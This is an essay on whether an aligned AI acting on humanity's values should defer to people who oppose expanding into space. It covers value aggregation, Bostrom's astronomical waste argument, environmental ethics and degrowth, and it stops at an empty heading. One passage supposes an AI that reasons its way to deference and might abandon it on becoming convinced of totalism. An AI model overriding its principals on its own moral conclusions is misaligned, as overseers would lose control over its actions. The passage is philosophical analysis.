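# Should aligned AI defer to people who reject expansionist visions of the future?

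## What an AI acting on humanity's values would have to decide

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, and an aligned AI is one that does so. Much of the theory concerns systems far more capable than any person, which could direct industry on Earth and, in time, in space. People disagree about what such a system should do. Some want expansion, which means using ever more matter and energy, on Earth and then in space, for the purposes of Earth-originating civilisation. Others make restraint claims, which are demands that some expansion not happen, because they want Earth, other planets or the whole cosmos left largely as they are. An AI acting on the values of humanity as a whole would have to take its aims from both groups.

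The usual definition of alignment leaves open what or whose values an AI should follow, as LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates the technical question of how to encode values so that a machine reliably acts on them from the normative question of which values it would be right to encode. Whether to defer to people who reject expansion is a normative question, but it presupposes a good answer to the technical one, which nobody yet has. *Justice After Identity* (2026) also distinguishes between intentions, preferences and values as targets for alignment. For example, an engineer may intend to mine the Moon this year, prefer a cheap mine to a costly one, and still value untouched landscapes.

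The simplest scheme would have the AI follow the wishes of one party, such as its owner. LaCroix's analysis shows that such a system can perform almost perfectly and still be misaligned, because it serves one group at the expense of others. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues from fair procedure that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and that programmers have no claim to a bigger vote than anyone else. The case for including everyone rests mainly on this fairness argument. Baum finds it circular to argue that crowds judge better than individuals, because somebody has to define "better" and the crowd cannot validate its own judgments. Current practice falls short of fair procedure. Some developers train models on a written "constitution" of principles, and according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a company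 board may in practice choose those principles.

### What goes in and what comes out

Value aggregation is any procedure that turns many people's values into one set of goals or limits for an AI. Baum identifies three decisions that every such procedure contains: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation in the narrow sense). Designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because any process it used to consult people would already have included some and left out others. Baum compares this to women gaining the vote, which in the United States and elsewhere first came about through a vote among men.

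Developers already aggregate values when they train chatbots, though they usually don't describe it that way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes the process. Paid annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. From many such choices, the developers fit a reward model, a function that gives every possible answer a single score, and then adjust the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. The survey includes a proof that, with unlimited data and no constraint on the scores, this method ranks answers exactly as the Borda rule does. An option's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

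An invented population of 100 people shows how such a detail can change the outcome. The options are to convert everything, to keep Earth and settle the rest, or to leave everything beyond Earth alone. Fifty-five people are expanders, who want everything settled and rank the options in that order. Thirty are home preservers, who want Earth and its surroundings kept; they rank the second option first and total conversion last. Fifteen are cosmic preservers, who want nothing beyond Earth altered and rank the options in reverse. Total conversion beats each rival by 55 votes to 45, for an average of 55. Keeping Earth gets 45 votes against total conversion and 85 against leaving space alone, for an average of 65, so it wins under Borda. But Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict. That turns the method into the Copeland rule, which counts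 pairwise contests won, and total conversion wins because it beats both rivals.

### The argument for expansion

The best-known argument for settling space is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with the observation that stars are pouring out energy that nobody uses. The argument's premises and conclusion are as follows.

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars.
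2. An average star could support about 10¹⁰ (ten billion) biological humans. If minds can run on computers, it could support far more. Advanced nanotechnology might draw 10⁴² operations per second from one star, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, which leaves room for 10²⁵ minds.
3. Those lives would be worth living.
4. A future is better the greater its total of wellbeing, so that more good lives make it better. Philosophers call this view totalism.
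5. Therefore nearly all the value that Earth-originating civilisation could bring about lies in space.

Multiplying the first two premises gives 10²³ biological humans alive at once, or 10³⁸ simulated ones. Bostrom expresses the same quantities as a rate of loss. By his estimate, 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for every century the supercluster stays unsettled, or about 10²⁹ a second. On the biological figure, the loss is still more than 10¹³ a second. He nevertheless advised putting safety ahead of speed. Earth now has roughly 10¹⁰ inhabitants, which on the most cautious version of the estimate is one part in ten trillion of what the supercluster could hold.

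In *The Ethics of Outer Space*, Baum (2016) reaches a similar disproportion by counting energy instead of people. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's radiation. A Dyson swarm, a shell of collectors around a star, would capture all of the star's radiation, and swarms around a billion stars would supply some 10¹⁸ times the energy available on Earth. Stars will also shine for about 10⁵ times as long as Earth stays habitable, which raises the multiple to 10²³.

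The numbers in the second premise rest on technology that nobody has built, and the higher one also requires that simulated people have experiences. Bostrom sets aside an even larger estimate, at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the energy that is otherwise lost. But the argument does not depend on such large figures. Even if the biological estimate were a million times smaller, space would still outweigh Earth by ten million to one. The third premise is more open to challenge than it looks. Bostrom calls it a weak assumption because people commonly think their present lives worthwhile, yet Baum observes that space has room for vastly more bad consequences as well as good ones. If the lives went badly, the same multiplication would count against expansion.

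Most of the philosophical disagreement concerns the fourth premise. One need not be a utilitarian to accept something close to it. Bostrom argues that the conclusion still holds if value lies in relationships, noble character or beauty, provided that some significant part of that value adds up across people and does not shrink much with distance in time. The conclusion is harder to defend on a person-affecting view, which holds that we owe consideration to people who exist or will exist, but nothing to those who never will. On that view, leaving a galaxy empty deprives nobody. Bostrom replies that medical advances might let some people now alive live long enough to enjoy the resources of other stars, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1 per cent. This reply also depends on a person's wellbeing continuing to rise as resources grow by many orders of magnitude,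 and Bostrom concedes that it is not obvious whether it would.

Many people favour expansion for reasons other than maximising total value. *We the Living* (Ćirković, 2026) defends space settlement as protection against human extinction, and opens with H. G. Wells's hope that science would bring humanity "great freedoms". Others are simply curious about what is out there. These motives usually justify less expansion than totalism does. A few self-sufficient settlements might satisfy someone who worries about extinction, and telescopes and probes can satisfy much of people's curiosity. A totalist has a reason to settle the next star however many are already settled. A scheme that records only whether people are for or against expansion misses this difference and most of the room for compromise.

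Expansion is also a stated aim of at least one company that builds advanced AI, SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for investors, gives the company's mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding the universe and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". It describes a hoped-for "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" that reaches Kardashev Type II, the stage at which a civilisation harnesses the full output of its star. These visions call for some scepticism because a prospectus is meant to sell shares. But it also warns investors that Elon Musk will be able to control the outcome of shareholder votes after the offering, which makes the worry about one party's wishes fairly concrete.

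Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has similarly predicted an era in which "we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy" (Burleigh, 2025, *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*). NDTV printed a longer quotation from the same interview, in which Hassabis made this conditional on everything going well and expected it only to begin in 2030. This is an executive's hopeful forecast, which is weaker than a company's declared mission.

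### Who objects

People who object to expansion into space do so for different reasons. Baum cites the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston, who held in 1986 that humans should preserve natural formations of a certain integrity wherever they find them, including on lifeless planets. Baum also cites Tony Milligan, who would allow settlement of lifeless or microbial worlds only for a sufficient reason. Other people want Earth left alone but have no opinion about other planets, and some already reject endless growth on Earth. Ćirković, who is scathing about the sceptics, adds several recent writers, among them Mary-Jane Rubenstein, John Traphagan and Adam Becker. Not all of these writers are asking for restraint. Traphagan asks which part of humanity a space colony would save, and Becker's line "We aren't leaving Earth" is, taken by itself, a prediction. Someone who thinks settlement is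 impossible has no reason to demand anything of an AI that could achieve it, at least until the AI starts settling space.

### Four grades of deference

An AI can defer to objectors to very different degrees, and whether it should defer depends on the degree. The table lists four, from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count their view | Gives objectors the same weight as everyone else | Cosmic preservers vote on settling Mars and lose, and the AI settles Mars |
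| Exempt them | Leaves the objectors' own lives alone | A village that refuses new technology goes on farming by hand |
| Reserve a place | Keeps a region out of expansion by rule | Earth and the Moon stay as they are while the AI settles other stars |
| Give them a veto | Holds back everywhere unless the objectors consent | Cosmic preservers refuse, and every other planet stays empty |

Counting objectors' values is the hardest grade of deference to refuse. Anyone who accepts value aggregation because it is fair has already agreed to it, and excluding people because they oppose expansion would decide the result in advance. But being counted may still give objectors nothing, as happens to the fifteen cosmic preservers in the invented population under either rule. Exemption gives objectors something definite without burdening others much. It helps people who want to live without the new technology,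 but not those who object to what happens to Mars.

If the AI kept the entire Solar System out of expansion, a totalist who accepts the astronomical waste argument would lose only one star in ten trillion. But on Bostrom's higher estimate, that star could support 10²⁵ minds, more than a million billion times the present human population. A strict totalist therefore has no reason to give up the Solar System for nothing, but could give it up for a modest return, such as the objectors' cooperation. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose preserving Earth and its vicinity for humans and other existing Earth life, and using the rest of the cosmos for the "radical optimization of moral value". This would give home preservers nearly everything they ask for, but cosmic preservers almost nothing.

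A veto is the only grade that guarantees cosmic preservers what they want, but the totalist could lose everything beyond Earth. It also gives one group power over everyone's future, which was the objection to following the owner's wishes. Cosmic preservers can reply that the two cases differ because a veto only blocks settlement, and people can lift it later, whereas nobody can restore a planet's billions of years of isolation once settlers have arrived. This reply has force only while people could realistically lift the veto. Someone could consistently support the first three grades but oppose a veto, or support a veto over Earth but only count the preservers' views when deciding about distant galaxies.

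An AI can come to any of these grades in two ways. Developers can instruct it, for instance, to keep Mars unaltered. Or the AI can weigh the matter itself and conclude that it ought to hold back, perhaps because it is unsure whether lifeless landscapes have value, or because overriding the objectors would be unfair. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, distinguishes combining moral considerations from combining the values of different people. An AI that reasons its way to deference is combining moral considerations, even when it is deciding how to combine people's values, so its treatment of objectors depends on its own moral conclusions.

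The two AIs would behave alike for a while. But if the reasoning AI later became convinced of totalism, it would see sparing whole planets as an enormous loss of value and might stop deferring, while the instructed AI would go on sparing Mars. The instructed AI, however, may miss harms that the writers of its rule did not foresee. If miners on Phobos, a moon of Mars, raise dust that drifts down onto the planet, an AI that knows only the rule may decide that dust does not count. Its protection also lasts only as long as whoever controls the instructions leaves them in place. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, wants advanced AI to be "not merely corrigible", meaning open to human correction, "but also loaded with good, reflective values". Objectors would also have reason to want both a written rule that does not depend on the AI's latest opinion about ethics and an AI that understands what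 the rule is for.

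## The case from environmental ethics for leaving nature alone

An objector's reasons for rejecting expansion determine how much restraint would satisfy them. Some of the most developed reasons come from environmental ethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what people owe to the natural world. Many philosophers in this field hold that nature has intrinsic value, meaning value that does not depend on its usefulness to anyone. If lifeless planets also have intrinsic value, breaking them up for raw material destroys something valuable, and supporters of expansion have to show that the gain is greater than the loss.

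### The last man

The best-known argument for intrinsic value is a thought experiment in Routley's *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* (1973), in which the last person left alive painlessly kills every animal and plant within reach. It challenges the liberal principle that people may do as they wish provided that they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves.

1. If the liberal principle is correct, the last man does nothing wrong, because nobody else is left to harm.
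2. The last man does do something wrong.
3. Therefore the liberal principle is incorrect, and people can act wrongly towards nature even when no other person suffers for it.

The second premise rests on intuition, and Routley supports it with further cases. In one, the last people, a large population left sterile by radiation, turn every forest into quarries and plantations, perhaps only to keep themselves busy. In another, the last man is an industrialist whose automated factories build cars and recycle them soon afterwards, so that gross world product keeps rising. This case comes close to what many objectors dislike about expansion, but it counts more against growth for its own sake than against totalism. A totalist can agree that the industrialist is behaving absurdly, since the cars improve nobody's life, and still want to fill the galaxy with people whose lives are worth living.

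One can also accept that the last man acts badly without accepting that nature has intrinsic value. The fault may lie in his character, because decent people are not vandals. Attfield's introduction to the anthology *The Ethics of the Environment* attributes this explanation to Thomas Hill and John Passmore, and gives Tom Regan's reply that an ideal of not being a vandal makes no sense unless the things destroyed have some value of their own. Regan's reply is not quite decisive, because a man who spent his last days smashing crockery would also seem to have something wrong with him, and few people think crockery has intrinsic value.

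A more important limit when applying the argument to space is that the last man destroys living things. The philosopher Donald Scherer imagined three planets, called Lifeless, Flora and Fauna, and judged that only the two with living things have value beyond their usefulness. Someone can therefore condemn the last man and still see nothing wrong with dismantling Mercury. Routley's own conclusion was also fairly modest. He held that an environmental ethic would keep some worthwhile parts of the Earth's surface free from substantial human interference.

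### Do lifeless worlds have value?

In *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, Rolston (1986) extends the argument to places where nothing lives.

1. Nature is "projective": it spontaneously produces ordered and varied things, from galaxies and landscapes to species and minds.
2. This creativity is valuable in itself, and all other value derives from it.
3. Some lifeless places are outstanding products of it.
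4. Therefore humans ought to preserve such places wherever they find them.

Craters illustrate the first premise. The collisions that made them were part of the process by which gravity formed the planets, including Earth, even though craters look like random damage. Rolston then gives six rules, under which we should respect places that deserve a proper name, exotic extremes, places of historical value, places of active or potential creativity, places of beauty, and places that transform our outlook. Jupiter's moon Callisto qualifies for its historical value, because its frozen surface preserves a record of a bombardment four billion years ago.

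The second premise is the weak one. A process may be valuable as a means because it once produced life, but it does not follow that everything else it produces is valuable too, just as sawdust is not valuable merely because it comes from a workshop that makes violins. Rolston would answer that this treats other planets as failed Earths, when each has its own history and form. He warns against assuming that only habitable places are good, and points out that people have belatedly learned to value Antarctica and the Sahara.

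Even if the argument succeeds, it supports reserves rather than a ban on using space. Rolston says that respect for human creativity "licenses the exploration and even the exploitation of space". In his view, every rock has some slight value, but value so widespread cannot guide decisions. He would let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on Mare Imbrium, a lava plain on the Moon, but not in the great crater Tycho, which has more history. He also thinks it is far too early to list reserves, just as it would have been foolish for Columbus to plan America's national parks.

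Tony Milligan makes a related case for the integrity of other worlds. According to Baum and Owe, Milligan finds value in astronomical processes and in the beauty of alien landscapes, and argues that it would be geocentric to impose Earth's standards of value on other planets. Baum and Owe suggest in reply that sufficiently advanced technology could make those landscapes more beautiful. If beauty is what matters, there is no special reason to protect the landscapes that already exist.

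Their main objection is that turning Earth into another dead planet could almost unthinkably be good, so it seems clearly good to turn dead planets into Earths. This intuition is strong, and Rolston partly concedes it when he allows that we may value Mars less than Earth. But the inference assumes that only the final state matters. Carlsmith (2024) recounts in *On green* that the philosopher G. A. Cohen disagreed. Cohen held that we have some reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, such as All Souls, his Oxford college, even when we could replace it with something better. On that view, both conversions would destroy something worth keeping, though losing Earth would be much worse. However, Cohen's reason applies to Mars only if Mars already has value, and even then it can be outweighed.

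Baum and Owe also limit their claim to "at least a large portion of the cosmos", which is compatible with Rolston's reserves. Their remaining disagreement with Rolston is largely about how much to preserve.

### Would spreading life serve nature better?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from ecological values. If ecosystems are valuable because they are complex, rich and diverse, then a forest is better than a desert, and a living Mars would be better than a dead one. Baum and Owe find this argument in several writers who favour terraforming, which means re-engineering a planet's environment so that life from Earth can survive there. This is a difficulty for people who object to expansion, because an environmentalist who cares most about life can end up supporting it.

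Preservationists reply that we do not judge wild places by how much lives in them. In *The Ethics of Terraforming*, Stoner (2022) asks readers to think of a barren place on Earth that they love, such as the white gypsum dunes of New Mexico. He expects most people would think it wrong to irrigate such a place. Kim Stanley Robinson, who wrote a trilogy of novels about terraforming Mars, has said that planting forests in Death Valley would be "a travesty". These examples show that greening a place can wrong it. They are weaker evidence about greening on a larger scale, since Earth has plenty of greenery and few gypsum dunefields, whereas nearly everything beyond Earth is barren. Someone could therefore oppose planting forests in Death Valley and still welcome a second living planet.

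Christopher McKay, a scientist who has written widely on terraforming, makes a case for it that preservationists find harder to dismiss. If microbes survive on Mars, they may be the remnant of life that flourished when the planet was warmer and wetter, and humans might then have reason to restore the old climate for the microbes' sake. Stoner considers this the most plausible argument for intervening on Mars. But it applies only if there is Martian life, and the restored planet might still be uninhabitable for humans. The restoration would also have to wait until scientists had studied Mars thoroughly. Carl Sagan, by contrast, thought that if Mars has microbes, humans should leave the planet to them.

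### Stoner's three arguments and the reply from survival

Stoner also makes a positive case against terraforming Mars, and tries to do so without any theory of intrinsic value. He starts from convictions that most people hold about Earth and applies them to Mars. The first concerns science. Explorers who found an island of living dinosaurs would be wrong to kill them all for dissection, because that would make every other study of the animals impossible. NASA likewise stores most of the material its spacecraft collected from the asteroid Bennu, so that later scientists can ask questions nobody has thought of yet. *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (Gottlieb 2019) sets out an earlier version of the argument, directed against any colony, in four steps.

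1. We have a pro tanto obligation, meaning one that stronger reasons can override, not to ruin objects of scientific interest for future study.
2. Colonising Mars would violate it.
3. No weightier moral consideration overrides the obligation in this case.
4. Therefore we ought not to colonise Mars.

Gottlieb accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because a colony could help humanity survive a catastrophe on Earth. He asks us to imagine a pyramid that contains our best chance of a cure for cancer, which we can reach only by destroying the pyramid and everything else in it. He thinks most people would go ahead even if the chance of success were only 30 per cent, his conservative estimate for a Mars colony. The survival of the human race matters more than a cure for cancer, so the case for Mars should be stronger.

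Stoner replies that the pyramid case assumes the very point in dispute, that the destructive option is the best one available. Asteroid deflection, vaccine research and better international institutions would cost less than terraforming and could bring results within decades, while terraforming might take thousands of years. If careful laboratory work were more likely to cure cancer, and sooner, we should leave the pyramid alone. Gottlieb had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that each measure on Earth guards against a narrow range of threats, whereas distance would protect a colony against many, including pandemics. He adds that Mars might also be a stepping stone to better refuges.

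Neither Gottlieb nor Stoner has the evidence to settle which strategy would save more people, and Stoner admits that his objection could grow weaker or stronger as we learn more. For a scheme that has to cover the whole cosmos, it matters more that a few self-sufficient settlements would provide most of the protection. So someone could accept everything Gottlieb says about Mars and still want nearly every other world left alone.

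Gottlieb observes that if the duty in the scientific argument ends once research is complete, it only delays colonisation, perhaps until people would have been ready anyway. Stoner extends the duty to research programmes that nobody has yet imagined, so it might never end. But advanced AI could greatly speed up the research, and scientists would probably learn less from the ten-thousandth icy moon than from the first. The argument therefore supports delaying colonisation and setting aside reserves that contain good examples of each kind of world.

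Stoner's second argument concerns wilderness. He borrows three of Rolston's rules and finds that many regions of Mars are extreme, beautiful and historically important, such as Valles Marineris, a canyon about ten times as long and wide as the Grand Canyon. He argues that we ought to tread lightly in such places on Mars, as we ought to on Earth. One might object that on Earth we balance wilderness against other uses, and that this argument leaves no room for balance. Stoner answers that terraforming leaves no room for it, since raising the temperature and air pressure would flood the lowlands and erode the highlands everywhere at once. This is a good answer, but it shows that the argument supports only reserves. A sealed town on an undistinguished plain might be acceptable if its effects stayed local.

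The third argument is about the vices of colonisation. European settlers in North America were often arrogant about lands they did not understand and blind to the beauty of unfamiliar things. They tried to eradicate wolves, for instance, without knowing what wolves did for the ecosystem. Stoner sees the same vices in Elon Musk, who calls Mars a "fixer-upper of a planet" and proposes to detonate nuclear bombs over its poles. But he concedes that people could terraform Mars humbly, with regret, and after learning all they could. The argument is therefore only a reason to take care in how people expand, and it does not rule out any expansion in advance.

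### Who argues for no alteration anywhere?

Cosmic preservers need an argument that covers every lifeless world, including the dull ones. One candidate is the "tread lightly" principle from Stoner's earlier work, which Gottlieb quotes. It requires visitors to a wilderness to leave no detectable trace after a suitable time. Since almost everything beyond Earth is wilderness and no permanent town could meet this standard, the principle would rule out all settlement of space. But it is much stricter than what most people accept on Earth, where cities stand on former wilderness.

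In *An Exploration of Environmental Values in Outer Space*, Lindquist (2022) builds on work by the philosopher Keekok Lee to argue that a place such as Mars has moral status, meaning that it counts in its own right when we decide what to do. Lindquist's reasons are that Mars is irreplaceable and that, unlike a hammer, it was not made to serve someone's purpose. If this is right, dead planets generally have moral status, whether or not they are beautiful or scientifically interesting.

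Lindquist's argument seems to cover too much, since a pebble on Mars also serves no outside purpose and has a history that no other pebble shares. Lindquist could say that some things are irreplaceable in a more important sense than others, but then the argument would require a ranking of places and begin to resemble Rolston's. Lindquist also does not call for humans to stay away, and the same work proposes parks on Mars and design rules for human settlements there.

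Almost all these philosophers, then, place a burden of proof on those who want to intervene in nature. Lindquist would permit terraforming for sufficiently strong reasons, Rolston would permit the destruction of a named place given an "overriding justification", and Milligan asks for a sufficient reason. This gives objectors very little against a totalist, who will regard the number of minds that a single star could support as sufficient reason to use any star. An AI that accepted the burden of proof but judged reasons as a totalist does would still convert everything. For the burden to protect anything, the scheme has to specify which reasons count as sufficient, or let someone other than totalists judge them.

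### Wild animals

The objections so far have been about whether nature has enough value to be worth preserving. Another objection is that nature as it stands contains much that is bad.

1. Many wild animals can suffer, and hunger, disease, parasites and predators make many of them do so.
2. Suffering is bad whoever undergoes it and whatever causes it.
3. If we can prevent something bad without causing anything comparably bad, we ought to.
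4. Advanced technology might let us prevent much of this suffering.
5. Therefore, once we have that technology, we ought not to preserve nature as it is.

The problem could be large. If a frog lays 2,000 eggs in her lifetime and the population is stable, about two of her offspring live to breed and the rest die first. How much this matters depends on how many of them could feel anything when they died, which nobody knows. Carlsmith notes that many effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, regard nature as a "horror-show" that humans should remake if possible.

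Preservationists can answer, first, that intervening would probably make things worse. Ecosystems are complicated, and the eradication of wolves shows how interventions can go wrong. This is a good reason for caution now, but it weakens as knowledge grows, and an AI capable of settling galaxies might understand ecosystems very well. They can also reply that the objection supports helping animals more than replacing them. An AI could treat diseases or reduce the number of young that starve while keeping the forest recognisable. People who want Earth preserved could accept some of this, though those who value wildness itself would lose part of what they care about.

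Because the last man kills painlessly, he also prevents all the suffering the animals would have gone through. Someone who believes that wild lives contain more suffering than happiness should think he does them a favour. Most people who consider the case do not react that way, which suggests that they either think wild lives are mostly worth living or value wild nature for something besides the welfare of its members. Alternatively, they may not have considered the suffering of animals such as frogs.

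In the invented population, the objection is serious for home preservers, because Earth has animals that can suffer. It does not apply to cosmic preservers who want Mars left as it is, because nothing on a lifeless planet suffers. It also gives them an argument against people who want to spread ecosystems through space, since those ecosystems might contain vast numbers of starving animals.

### Can an attitude count?

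Carlsmith suggests that the arguments so far may miss something. *On green* takes its title from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which green stands for nature and tradition. Carlsmith uses the colour for an outlook that includes respect for things one has not made and does not control. He imagines someone casually cutting down an ancient redwood for timber. This seems wrong to him because the person seems to lack respect for the tree. The usual explanations do not capture this. He is not thinking of undiscovered medicines, other people's enjoyment of the tree, or the animals that live in it, and he does not think that the tree is conscious or has rights.

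Carlsmith acknowledges that this attitude favours large, old and impressive things in a way that looks arbitrary, and that it might turn out to be confused and not survive reflection. His best guess is that much of the value of the future lies in more radical change. He also points out that "nature" by itself gives no guidance, because people are part of nature and so is whatever they do to a redwood. That last problem is manageable here because Baum and Owe define natural processes as those that technological civilisation has not altered. This definition is clear enough for Mars, though less so for the English countryside.

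Respect is nevertheless hard to aggregate with other values. Most aggregation procedures require people to rank or score outcomes, but the outlook Carlsmith describes is more a way of responding to the world we are in than a ranking of possible worlds. Someone who respects Mars would probably think that recording their respect as a preference for as many untouched planets as possible misrepresents it. An AI acting on that preference would wreck one planet to save two others, and might build new planets in order to leave them untouched.

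Respect for nature could be recorded in at least two better ways. The first is to describe outcomes more finely, so that people can rank "Mars altered on a whim" below "Mars altered after long study to save lives". This works with existing voting rules, but it multiplies the options, and people would have to judge cases they have never considered. The second is to limit what the AI may do, such as with a rule against altering a named world except for listed reasons. This is closer to how respect works in ordinary life, but like any written rule, it will miss unforeseen cases.

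Routley's deeper objection is that procedures that add up human preferences make the fate of everything else depend on what people happen to like. If every voter detested dingoes because of mistaken beliefs about how they behave, the recommendation under such a procedure would be to exterminate them. Whether the blue whale survives, he argues, should not depend on "what humans know or what they see on television". A cosmic preserver could add that recording the claim "Mars matters" as "fifteen people in a hundred would like Mars left alone" changes its meaning.

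Part of the answer depends on what intrinsic value is. According to Rolston, the philosopher J. Baird Callicott holds that people confer value on a sequoia by valuing it, even though they value it for its own sake and not for its timber. If so, counting the people who value the tree is a reasonable way to find out how much it matters. Rolston thinks that people discover the value, and Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, deny that defining value as human-centred can settle the question. If people do discover value, a vote is at best fallible evidence of what nature is worth.

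But totalists are in the same position, since they believe that future lives matter whether or not anyone votes for them, and counting votes turns that claim into a preference. Unless designers build in one side's answer, they have to rely on people's judgments about value, including mistaken ones. They can reduce the damage by correcting factual errors before counting, as with the dingoes. They can also record what objectors believe is owed to a place separately from what they would enjoy, so that nobody treats an offer of a pleasant life elsewhere as full compensation for the loss of Mars.

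## Degrowth and other reasons to refuse expansion

People can object to expansion without believing that lifeless places such as craters have value. Some want rich countries to consume less, for the sake of poorer people and life on Earth. Others expect space settlement to bring war, tyranny or suffering, or think nobody loses anything if distant stars stay empty. Most of these objections rest partly on predictions, and an advanced AI could make some of them false. A designer therefore needs to know how much of each objection would remain if the predictions behind it proved false.

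### What degrowth holds

Degrowth is a proposal for rich countries to plan a reduction in the energy and materials they use. Parrique (2025), in *Defining degrowth*, compared 115 definitions and proposed one with five parts. In his definition, degrowth reduces production and consumption, aims to shrink ecological footprints, is planned democratically by citizens, is fair, and secures people's wellbeing. The reduction ends once the economy reaches a smaller, stable size. Parrique expects GDP to fall, but he argues that equating degrowth with a recession is like confusing a diet with an amputation because both cause weight loss.

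*Post-growth* (Kallis, Hickel and colleagues, 2025) groups degrowth with other views that give up GDP growth as a goal. Supporters of these views would still expand useful services such as health care while cutting goods that are less necessary and more damaging.

1. Rich countries put more pressure on the planet than it can sustain, and must reduce that pressure quickly.
2. They cannot reduce it quickly enough while their economies keep growing.
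3. Once people have enough, further growth does little for their wellbeing.
4. Therefore rich countries should plan to produce and consume less.

France illustrates the first premise. According to Parrique, its ecological footprint is 4.5 global hectares per person, while its land and waters can supply only 2.4. There is also an egalitarian reason for asking rich countries to cut back first. *Post-growth economics* cites an estimate that they gained $242 trillion worth of resources and labour from poorer countries through unequal exchange between 1990 and 2015. The figure depends on what prices one considers fair, but the complaint about who benefits from growth doesn't require an exact sum.

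### Can growth be separated from damage?

The second premise is an empirical claim about decoupling, or breaking the link between economic growth and environmental damage. In relative decoupling, material use or emissions grow more slowly than GDP. In absolute decoupling, they fall while GDP rises. Kallis and colleagues argue that even absolute decoupling is insufficient unless material use and emissions fall far enough to keep the economy within planetary boundaries, which are scientists' estimates of how much pressure the Earth can safely bear.

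For materials, they find that relative decoupling is common but see no evidence of sustained absolute decoupling. One explanation is the rebound effect, in which people buy more of something when efficiency makes it cheaper. Estimates for the United States, Britain and some other European countries put the rebound in energy use at 78 to 101 per cent, so extra demand cancelled most or all of the savings. The record on carbon is better, as several rich countries cut their emissions between 2005 and 2015 while their economies grew, even counting the emissions from making their imports. But to stay within a fair share of the world's remaining carbon budget, Britain would have to cut emissions by 10 per cent a year and Sweden by 12 per cent, about double their existing commitments.

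Ordinary economic growth makes the hard task of cutting emissions somewhat harder. An economy that must cut emissions by 10 per cent a year has to cut emissions per unit of output by 10 per cent a year if it does not grow, and by about 12 per cent if it grows by 2 per cent a year. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, worry about the much faster growth that some researchers expect from advanced AI. If output grew by 30 per cent a year, the required cut would be about 31 per cent, and the second premise would become much more plausible.

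Kallis and colleagues, prominent advocates of post-growth, acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether sufficient decoupling is feasible, and that past failure does not prove it impossible. They recommend caution because little time is left to prevent serious damage. That is a reasonable argument about the next few decades, but it has little bearing on a civilisation with far better technology.

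### Is enough better than more?

The third premise supports the ethical claim that people should aim for enough instead of always seeking more. Kallis and colleagues report that countries now tend to meet basic social goals, such as ending hunger and providing safe water and good education, at a GDP of around $15,000 per person. The evidence on happiness is more disputed. Richer people report being happier than poorer ones at any given time, but populations do not seem to become happier as they grow richer over the years, a pattern economists call the Easterlin paradox. Critics have challenged the second finding, and results vary with the countries, period and measure of wellbeing studied.

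Some advocates of degrowth would want limits even if resources were plentiful. In the *Introduction for Limits*, Kallis argues that people can limit their wants once they see the world as abundant, whereas a belief in scarcity drives them to pursue growth. O'Neill and colleagues also want communities to decide together what is enough, partly because unlimited pleasure can leave people unable to enjoy anything.

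The evidence about income does not rebut the totalist case for expansion, however, because it concerns how much each person has, while the astronomical waste argument is mostly about how many people there are. A totalist can agree that a second fortune does little for someone who already has one, and conclude that the money should support an additional person instead. Diminishing returns would then be a reason to have more people. To resist this conclusion, supporters of degrowth need a further premise that studies of GDP cannot establish, such as the claim that adding happy people does not make the world better.

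O'Neill and colleagues apply the idea of enough to AI by proposing satisficing, which means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. An AI that tried to meet everyone's needs within planetary boundaries would probably be less dangerous than one that maximised GDP. But once it had met every threshold on Earth, the goal would give it no guidance about the other ten trillion stars in the supercluster. Expanders and cosmic preservers could both accept such a goal and still disagree about everything beyond Earth.

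### What if industry left the Earth?

Clean energy would answer only part of the ecological case. In *Clean energy won't save us*, Hickel argues that people would use unlimited clean energy as they now use fossil fuels, including to clear forests and build more meat farms. Moving industry into space would answer more of the case, because mines, smelters and their waste would leave Earth too. Jeff Bezos, the founder of the rocket company Blue Origin, proposes roughly this. He agrees that energy use on Earth cannot keep growing, and concludes that people should use the resources of the solar system, which he says could support a trillion people.

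Moving heavy industry off Earth would protect the planet only if people did not use the new wealth to build over more of it. Cheap metal from asteroids could cause its own rebound if people used it to build more roads, houses and airports. O'Neill and colleagues recommend caps on resource use for this kind of problem. An AI that moved heavy industry into space and enforced caps on land and material use on Earth would meet most of the ecological argument for degrowth.

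Expanding into space would not make endless growth possible. The science journalist Adam Becker calculates in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that if energy use keeps growing at its current rate, people will need the Sun's entire output in 1,350 years. A little over a millennium later, they would need the energy of every star in the Milky Way. This is a good argument against growing at a constant percentage forever, but not against settling the galaxy over millions of years.

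The egalitarian claim would still apply after the move, since a few companies could own the asteroids as easily as they own data centres, though a fair division of ownership might answer it. The claim that enough is better than more would still apply in full, because it doesn't depend on pollution. But it is mostly about how rich societies on Earth should live, and someone can hold it without a view about Mars.

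### The critics of longtermism

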